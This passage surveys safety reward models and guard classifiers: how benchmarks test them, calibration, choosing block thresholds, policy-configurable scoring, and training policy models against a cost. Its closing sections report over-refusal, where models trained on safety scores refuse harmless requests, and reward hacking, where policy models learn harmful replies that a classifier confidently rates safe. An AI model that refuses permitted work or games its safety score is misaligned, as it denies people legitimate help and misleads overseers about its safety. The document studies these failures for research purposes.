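### Safety results on current benchmarks

Reward models have since become very good at common safety tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs of the original RewardBench with sets of four replies. The safety part has 450 prompts, and a model must score the one correct reply highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 21 leading models listed in the paper scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on safety, but only 35.0% to 66.3% on following precise instructions, so safety is one of the easier parts of the benchmark.

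The benchmark is also mostly a test of refusal. Each set combines one reply that declines a request with three that comply, so a reward model that only recognised refusals could do very well. Recent chat models declined so consistently that the researchers needed special instructions to get enough harmful replies from some of them. The three replies that comply may differ greatly in harm, but the benchmark never compares them with one another. Grading them would be an inexpensive way to add a severity test, since 450 prompts with three such replies each contain 1,350 pairs.

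The labels seem sound. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged only six safety items in RewardBench 2, fewer than in any other part it reviewed. In one, the reply labeled correct refuses to write a television script on copyright grounds, while a rejected reply offers harmless fan fiction.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it is. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 replies. But the tasks covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so this is weak evidence about choosing safe replies. When the researchers used 17 reward models to train policy models, benchmark scores predicted the results much less well. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results because they and the policy model started from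 different language models.

An average over several skills can also hide a large drop in safety. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for keeping language models that judge replies up to date with people's preferences. On RewardBench 2, the method improved results on five of the six skills, but safety accuracy fell from 81.43% to 50.36% for the smaller model and from 81.09% to 57.29% for the larger one. The training had no specific safety goal. When six skills are weighted equally, a 31-point fall in one lowers the average by only about five points, which gains in the others can easily offset.

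The original RewardBench now leaves little room for improvement. A reward model in *ARES* (2026) averaged 97.6% on the benchmark's safety part. Training on new safety data raised accuracy on one weak group of prompts from 78.7% to 94.8%.

Results are lower on pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, many of which contain two safe or two unsafe replies. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports results for several small judge models on these pairs and on the safety pairs of another benchmark, RMB:

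| Judge model | RMB safety pairs | *PKU-SafeRLHF* pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 80.3% | 68.0% |
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B | 80.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.4% | 66.0% |

A drop of 12 to 13 points could mean that the judges found it harder to order two unsafe replies. It could equally come from pairs of safe replies or from noisier labels, and *RM-OPD* does not separate these cases.

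Other benchmarks vary something other than harm. RM-Bench has 441 safety items, each at three levels of difficulty. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the levels reflect how subtle the error in the worse reply is, and RM-Bench also tests whether polished style misleads a model. A "hard" item is therefore hard to judge but not necessarily more or less harmful. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists refusals and other safety responses as separate parts of the data, which makes it possible to check whether a model simply favours refusals. The safety items in *RMGAP* (2026) compare four replies that differ in style. Jiang and colleagues do test ordering by severity, but their pairs change the strictness of the rule and keep the reply the same.

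None of these benchmark papers breaks down its safety results by how harmful the replies are. MRMBench, the probing benchmark from Wang and colleagues, comes closest. Its probes don't test the score itself, but its hard version has a separate class for minor harm. Most reward models lost fewer than ten points on harmlessness when this class was added, which is a small drop given that chance falls from about 50% to 33% with balanced classes.

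Wang and colleagues also found correlations above 0.8 between results on the hard version and the quality of policy models trained with the same reward models. These correlations are weaker evidence for the benchmark than their size suggests, because they trained the ten reward models on different amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and more data probably improved both the benchmark results and the policy models. They also measured harmlessness with XSTest, which mainly tests whether a model refuses the right prompts.

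### Checking a score without reference labels

A developer working in a less common language or a specialised field may have no graded replies to test against. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for this situation in *When No Benchmark Exists*. Their tool, SimpleAudit, compares whole chat models instead of single replies. One language model, the auditor, plays a user in a set of scenarios, and the chat model under test answers. A judge model then grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4 (the safest result). The overall score is the average grade, rescaled to 0 to 100.

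The first check is whether the score responds to a known difference in safety. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with copies altered to remove their ability to refuse. With capable auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of its altered copy at least 89% of the time, and every time for some models.

They next checked whether the score depends mainly on the chat model rather than on the auditor or the judge. They used partial η², the share of variation that one factor explains once the others are accounted for, so the shares need not add up to 1. It was 0.52 for the chat model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The chat model mattered most, but a different auditor or judge could still change the score considerably.

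The last check is whether repeated runs agree. For ordinary models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, while the average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. The second figure is misleadingly small if the nine runs were among the ten in the reference average, as they probably were. If single runs vary this much, a ten-run average has a standard error of about 3 points. Ten runs are enough to detect a 15-point difference between two models, but not always a 5-point difference.

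Gautam and colleagues say that passing these checks does not prove that a score measures safety in real use. Passing them also does not show that a score tracks severity, because the altered models differ from the ordinary ones mainly in whether they refuse. A score that only separated safe from unsafe conversations could pass all three checks.

Gautam and colleagues' comparison of judges is more useful here. They treated GPT-5's grades as the reference and counted how often smaller judges gave a severe failure one of the two mildest grades. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so in 44% of cases. The rate was about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, and 4% when GPT-5 graded a second time. A judge can make such errors and still rank the chat models correctly, so they reject rank correlation as the way to choose a judge. A developer can test a safety score in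 the same way, by counting how many grade 3 replies score as well as a typical grade 0 or 1 reply.

They also report the share of scenarios that end in the most severe failure, because an average can hide such failures. Suppose one chat model gets a 4 in seven scenarios and a 0, the most severe failure, in the eighth, while another gets a 3 in all eight. Their averages are 87.5 and 75 out of 100, so the first model looks safer despite its severe failure.

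A comparison of two families of chat models in Norwegian shows that this matters in practice. Borealis and Gemma 3 each went through 36 scenarios ten times. The largest Borealis model scored 6.0 points higher than the Gemma model of the same size and had a lower overall rate of critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). But in the scenarios about language, its rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than the Gemma model's. Borealis was also still far from safe, scoring 43.7 out of 100.

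A developer can adapt the check for known differences to test severity directly. For example, R4 urges the user to post the neighbour's details online. The developer can write versions of it that reveal only a first name, then a street, then a full address with the hours when the neighbour is home alone. Each version is more dangerous than the one before, so the safety score should fall at every step, and nobody has to grade the replies. Rewordings that add no new information should leave the score almost unchanged. If the score fails this test, it does not track severity even within one kind of harm. It may pass and still go wrong when comparing different kinds, such as harassment and cruelty to an animal, so the developer still needs people's judgements for those comparisons.

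## Setting thresholds and training a model on the score

Developers mainly use a safety score to block replies and to train a policy model. Training is the harder use because the score has to stay accurate while the policy model learns to raise it.

### What a score says about the chance of harm

A score is calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs. For example, if a model gives each of 100 replies an 80% chance of being unsafe, raters should find about 80 of them unsafe. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

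A cost from a ranking model isn't a probability, but a developer can convert it into one by labelling some replies as safe or unsafe and fitting two numbers, a and b:

**P(unsafe) = σ(a × cost + b)**

Here b moves the zero point and a stretches or shrinks the scale. If a model already gives probabilities, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single constant T, is often enough. With T = 2, log-odds of 4 become 2, and the probability falls from 98% to 88%. The order of the replies stays the same, and none crosses the 50% line.

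*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, and temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But a well-calibrated model can still filter poorly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem, flagging 85% of harmless items.

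A guard model can be accurate but badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well but have less reliable confidence estimates than a competing guard. It also counts the wrong decisions that a model makes with more than 90% confidence. These errors are the worst for an operator because a small change in the cut-off won't correct them.

### Choosing a cut-off

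With calibrated probabilities, the cut-off follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm does damage F and a missed harm does damage M, blocking is the better choice when:

**P(unsafe) > F / (F + M)**

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block every reply with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. A miss is much worse for R6, the deadly attack, than for R3, the insult, so no single cut-off on P(unsafe) suits both. The operator needs either a score that reflects severity or a separate probability for each grade.

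The probabilities also depend on how common harm is. About half of Hu's test items were harmful, while most real traffic is harmless. Suppose a model calibrated on a half-harmful set gives a reply a 90% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real replies are harmful, and harmful and harmless replies otherwise look the same, the odds fall to 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance. The labelled replies should therefore come from the product where the filter will run.

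Many developers skip the probabilities and choose the cut-off directly:

1. Label a sample of replies under the policy that the filter has to enforce.
2. Score them and count the misses and false alarms at every possible cut-off.
3. Choose the cut-off with the best result, such as the fewest misses with at most 1% false alarms.
4. Check the result on replies that played no part in the choice.

A low limit on the false alarm rate requires a large sample of harmless replies. With 200 replies, a 1% limit allows only two false alarms, so one odd reply can move the cut-off a long way.

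### FlexGuard's risk score

FlexGuard gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 100, and Ding and colleagues suggest cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. If R3 scores 30, R4 and R5 score about 50 and R6 scores 90, the strict policy blocks all four, the moderate policy allows only the insult (R3), and the loose policy blocks only the attack (R6).

FlexGuard's training scores come from grading single replies, not from comparing them. Ding and colleagues gave a language model a written scoring guide and had it assign each training example a harm category and a score, with reasons. They then adjusted the scores to fit the safe/unsafe labels already in the data, squeezing those for safe examples into the range 0 to 40 and those for unsafe examples into 40 to 100. They first trained FlexGuard to imitate these judgements, then used reinforcement learning to reward it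 for naming the right category and giving a score close to the target.

The adjustment can make a policy block replies it is supposed to allow. If the grading model gives R3 a 30 and the dataset labels it unsafe, its new score is 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58. A moderate policy with a cut-off of 40 would then block R3, an insult it is supposed to allow. By the same formula, R4's score rises from 50 to 70, above the loose cut-off. On average, the adjustment still raised the F1 score on replies from 75.3 to 77.7 before reinforcement learning.

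Ding and colleagues tested FlexGuard on 2,000 replies, half of them benign and the rest spread evenly over four levels of harm. The top two rows of this table follow from that mix and show what two simple filters would score:

| F1 on replies | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 53.7 |
| Perfect at telling benign from harmful, blind to severity | 100 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 84.1 |
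| Qwen3Guard, tuned cut-offs | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5, told the policy | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| FlexGuard, cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-offs | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 80.3 |

The loose column is the best test of severity, because a filter can beat 66.7 there only by telling moderate harm from high harm. On replies, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard both beat 66.7 easily, with Qwen3Guard only 2.9 points behind. So an ordinary classifier's probability contains more information about severity here than its uneven results suggest. Qwen3Guard did worst under the strict policy, where severity doesn't matter. FlexGuard's advantage was much larger on users' prompts, where it scored 78.3 under the loose policy and Qwen3Guard scored 67.1.

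Tuning helped FlexGuard most under the loose policy, perhaps because the adjustment had pushed moderate harms above 60. But tuning for F1 can also fail badly. The guard model WildGuard scored exactly 66.67 on replies under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one. Blocking every reply would give the same scores, so its tuned cut-offs probably did that. Setting a limit on false alarms would avoid this.

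FlexGuard can't be much better than the grades it learned from. The grading model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's five-level grades for replies. That isn't necessarily high, because a label that only separated benign replies from harmful ones, without error, would reach 0.71 if the five levels were equally common and 0.93 if half the replies were benign.

### Scores with nothing in the middle

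A cut-off is useful only if scores differ near it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The verdict's probability was practically 0 or 1 for 99.8% of items.

Such a score gives an operator little control over the false alarm rate. If 5% of harmless replies get the maximum score of 1, any cut-off that blocks replies at all will block at least that 5%, even if the operator can accept only 1%. Na found that the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when held to a 1% false alarm rate. A likely cause is that the written reasoning settles the verdict before the model states it, so the probability no longer shows how close the case was.

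Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, skips the reasoning and calculates a probability in one pass. Its calibration error was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. It was slightly better at detecting harmful replies (an F1 score of 77.3 against 76.6) and about 150 times faster. Setting aside the half of cases where it was least confident lowered its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator could therefore send replies with uncertain scores to human reviewers, which isn't possible when nearly every score is 0 or 1.

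ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a reply after every sentence. In one test it stopped 95% of harmful replies before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. That rate is too high for most chatbots, and repeated checks make it worse because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

### When the policy changes

Moving a cut-off makes a policy stricter or looser for every kind of harm at once, so it can't implement a rule such as "allow insults but forbid any personal data". The Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) from Jiang and colleagues instead takes the policy as text input along with the conversation, and its score is the log-odds of answering "safe" rather than "unsafe".

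In CSRM's main training pairs, the reply stays the same and the policy differs. Suppose a strict policy forbids insults, harassment and attacks, and a lax one forbids only attacks. R3, the insult, should get a higher safety score under the lax policy. Nobody has to label the pair, because the order follows from the policies.

Jiang and colleagues built the pairs as follows:

1. For each category of harm, such as violence, a language model listed subcategories and sorted them by severity.
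2. A language model wrote policy descriptions that forbid the worst few subcategories and allow the rest, with the line in a different place each time.
3. A classifier judged real conversations under each description.
4. The researchers kept a pair of descriptions only if the stricter one almost always caught what the laxer one caught.

The last step is needed because language models don't always write what they are asked to. Some descriptions that were meant to be laxer made the classifier flag more conversations. For each pair, the researchers took the conversations that were unsafe under the laxer description and measured the share that were also unsafe under the stricter one. They kept the pair if they could be 95% confident that the true share was above 95%, based on the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence bound for proportions.

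This test is demanding, because a pair with no exceptions needs at least 59 conversations to pass and a pair with one exception needs 93. The researchers sampled at most 200 harmful conversations per category from one dataset and 100 from another. A description that forbids only the rarest and worst harms will often catch fewer than 59 of these conversations, so the filter probably removes many of the pairs that would teach the model to recognise severe harm. The filter also relies on the classifier's judgement. When two of the researchers checked 100 pairs that had passed, they agreed with the intended order in 85%.

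Jiang and colleagues also added rules written for particular conversations, some of which make an otherwise safe reply unsafe. They then trained CSRM on ranking and safe/unsafe classification together. In a test on a smaller model, adding a margin to the ranking loss made results worse. The filter shows that one policy is stricter than another but not by how much, so a fixed margin imposes a gap that the data don't support.

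The researchers measured how often each model gave the safer item in a pair the higher score:

| Model | Safe RLHF pairs | BeaverTails policy pairs | WildGuardMix policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 59.4% | 65.1% | 53.2% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 59.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (CSRM's base model) | 64.2% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| CSRM without either addition | 66.1% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
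| CSRM with strictness pairs only | 76.6% | 76.2% | 65.7% |
| CSRM | 76.3% | 78.2% | 64.8% |

CSRM outperforms the classifiers partly because of its training. The two sets of policy pairs were built in the same way as its training pairs, and Jiang and colleagues say they don't claim that these results carry over to other kinds of pairs. The Safe RLHF pairs contain two real replies, but CSRM was also trained on Safe RLHF data, while the other models weren't trained to rank. The cost models from Dai and colleagues got 74% to 76% on their own test pairs, so 76.3% is about what an ordinary cost model achieves, although the pairs were selected differently.

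In a comparison between versions of CSRM, strictness pairs raised accuracy on Safe RLHF pairs by 10.5 points, so comparing policies seems to help a model compare replies as well. The conversation-specific rules did not improve accuracy on those pairs, but they helped the model follow unfamiliar policies, raising the F1 score on one benchmark from 0.815 to 0.946.

In the results Jiang and colleagues report, the strictness pairs improved calibration more than the conversation-specific rules only on WildGuardMix, although the paper credits the pairs with most of the improvement. On BeaverTails, the strictness pairs lowered the calibration error from 0.056 to 0.049, and the rules lowered it to 0.017. The rules also helped more on the benchmark of unfamiliar policies.

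An operator who uses a model like this has to write the policy carefully, because leaving something out of the list of forbidden things isn't enough to allow it. CSRM classified 84.3% of replies that broke a rule in the policy as unsafe. Deleting the rule lowered that share by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8. Contradictions are riskier still, since CSRM flagged only 8.8% of privacy violations when the policy both forbade and allowed them, compared with 95.6% when the policy only forbade them.

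### A fixed penalty or a limit

A policy model needs to be helpful as well as safe, so its training has to combine a helpfulness reward with a cost. The simplest way is a fixed penalty:

**Total reward = helpfulness − ν × cost**

The weight ν determines how much a reply's cost counts against its helpfulness, and it is difficult to set. Suppose R2, the refusal, has a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −4, and R3, the insulting advice, has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of 1. Their totals are 4ν and 2 − ν, so the policy model learns to give the insulting advice if ν is below 0.4 and to refuse if it is above 0.4. The right value depends on the scale of both scores, which changes whenever the developer retrains either model.

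Dai and colleagues set a limit on cost instead. They train the policy model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, which the developer sets according to how much harm is acceptable. The training program still subtracts a weighted cost, but it raises the weight when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under. The limit requires a cost with a meaningful zero point, which the safety labels provide.

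A limit on the average cost lets very safe replies offset harmful ones. With the costs above and a limit of 0, a policy model could give the insulting advice 80% of the time, refuse 20% of the time, and still average 0. If R6 had a cost of 8, a model that gave attack instructions a third of the time and refused otherwise would also average 0. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of 0 or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead and added an adjustable safety allowance. A developer could also count every negative cost as 0, so that refusals can't offset harmful replies.

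Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, over three rounds of data collection and training. On their test prompts, the share of replies that raters called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also compared the models' replies directly, and the resulting ratings imply that they would find the final model's reply less harmful than the original's about 80% of the time and more helpful about 89% of the time. Not all of this improvement is due to the limit, since each round also brought new data. The share of harmful replies also doesn't reflect severity, so an insult counts as much as an attack.

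To test the effect of the limit, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better but still did worse than the adaptive method on both goals. This is good evidence that the adaptive method saves the work of tuning a fixed weight, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could match it, because if the adaptive weight settles at some value, a fixed weight of that value has the same ideal solution.

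Using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost worked much less well, though Pandit and colleagues found the opposite with their own classifier. Dai and colleagues explain the weaker result by saying that comparisons show the policy model which way to improve, while labels only show the line between safe and unsafe replies.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI used another way to combine the two goals when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1:

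**Reward = helpfulness × safety**

A reply with a clear or severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Replies with milder violations score between 0 and the maximum. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. Older models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Under this reward, a model can answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the dangerous details.

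A less safe reply can still earn a higher reward if it is helpful enough. If R3, the insulting advice, has a helpfulness of 0.8 and a safety of 0.7, its reward is the product, 0.56. A flat refusal like R2, with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a safety of 1, gets 0.1, so the model would learn to prefer R3. That may be reasonable for an insult, but the safety score has to fall fast enough for worse harms that the model doesn't learn to prefer those replies too.

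Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, one trained to refuse and one trained with the new method. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and another language model graded most of the results. In the controlled comparison, the new method made replies safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It left safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, but it made safe replies to malicious requests more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

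Unusually, the paper also measures how harmful the remaining unsafe replies were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This percentage can fall simply because a model produces more mild failures, but GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts.

The human ratings are stronger evidence because reviewers rated all replies and also judged the controlled pair. The new method produced 33% fewer replies that they rated clearly unsafe, and GPT-5 Thinking produced 50% fewer than o3.

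These results suggest that a graded safety score can make a policy model's mistakes less severe, but they don't isolate the effect of the grading. The new method also rewarded indirect help and started from different example replies, and either change could lead a model to leave out dangerous details. Training a third version with the same method but a two-valued safety score would show how much the grading contributes.

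### Refusing too much

A refusal is nearly always safe, so a policy model trained on safety alone can get a high score by refusing everything. Errors in the score make over-refusal worse. If a cost model penalizes replies for containing the word "kill", the policy model learns to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill time at an airport.

Jiang and colleagues trained a small policy model to follow five different safety policies. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the safety scorer, the trained models averaged 0.90 for safety and 3.6 for helpfulness. With CSRM, they averaged 0.81 and 4.8. CSRM had the best combined score under all five policies, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that it reduces needless refusals. But its models were also less safe under all five, so an operator who cares mainly about safety might prefer the stricter Llama scorer.

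The remedy is to reward helpfulness on harmless requests during training and to test for refusals afterwards. But the older tests are becoming less useful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models scored close to the limit on them. A low refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses nothing, so *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology questions, includes 15 requests that a well-trained model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

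### Exploiting the score

Training pushes a policy model towards whatever scores well, including harmful replies wrongly scored as safe. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three main forms of this reward hacking in questions about images: refusing harmless requests, inventing evidence to justify a decision, and repeating one template for everything.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tracked the problem during training. They rewarded replies to harmful prompts with 1 minus the probability of harm given by Jev, a commercial safety classifier. Before training, they checked Jev on 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, and it rated 30 of them as safe with high confidence. All of its high-confidence errors favoured harmful replies.

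The researchers then tracked how many harmful replies were confidently rated safe during training, and what share of all remaining harmful replies these made up. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful at the start and Jev misses 20 of them. If training leaves 20 harmful replies and Jev misses 10, the number missed has halved, but the share missed has risen from a tenth to half.

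In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev missed fell, though the fall was statistically clear in only seven. The policy models became safer, but in most runs Jev missed a larger share of the harm that remained. A developer who watches only the training score would therefore overestimate how safe the model is.

Results were worse when the reward was 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", with the amount of missed harm rising in both runs. This may be because a probability still rewards a reply for becoming safer after it has crossed the 50% line, while a yes/no reward does not. The result counts against two-valued rewards and weakens the claim by Jiang and colleagues that safety classifiers are unfit to serve as rewards. When Lee and colleagues combined Jev's probability with a reward for helpfulness, the success rate of harmful requests on a standard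 benchmark fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

The measurements of missed harm are rough because they rely on labels from another guard model, Qwen3Guard. When people checked replies that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they found only 13.3% harmful. Some of the apparent changes in missed harm may therefore reflect Qwen3Guard's false alarms.

Adding a second automatic judge may not help much. Two other guard models each missed about half of the 30 replies that Jev had missed, but would have missed only about three if their errors were independent of Jev's. People also found ten harmful replies from late in training that Jev had confidently passed, and no language model the researchers tried, including the most advanced, caught more than one of them. Ten replies is a small sample, but the result suggests that developers should have people read some of the highest-scoring replies throughout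 training and add the harmful ones to the score's training data.

### Training without a separate score

Some methods skip the score and train the policy model directly on pairs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use pairs in which raters chose the more helpful reply, plus a safe/unsafe label for each reply. If the more helpful reply is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, so that the policy model learns to prefer the safe one. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. The resulting loss resembles DPO with an extra margin for pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe reply, and an earlier method, SafeDPO, is a special case of BSO. The margin needs tuning, since too large a value made a small model overcautious without making it any safer. BSO balanced safety and helpfulness better than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO in the researchers' tests, but most of those tests relied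 on the cost model from Dai and colleagues, which Pandit and colleagues found unreliable on safe replies. The method is simple, and runs take under an hour on one processor. But it ignores severity, because a policy model that sees no pairs of unsafe replies never learns that an insult is better than instructions for an attack. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to settings that need graded labels.
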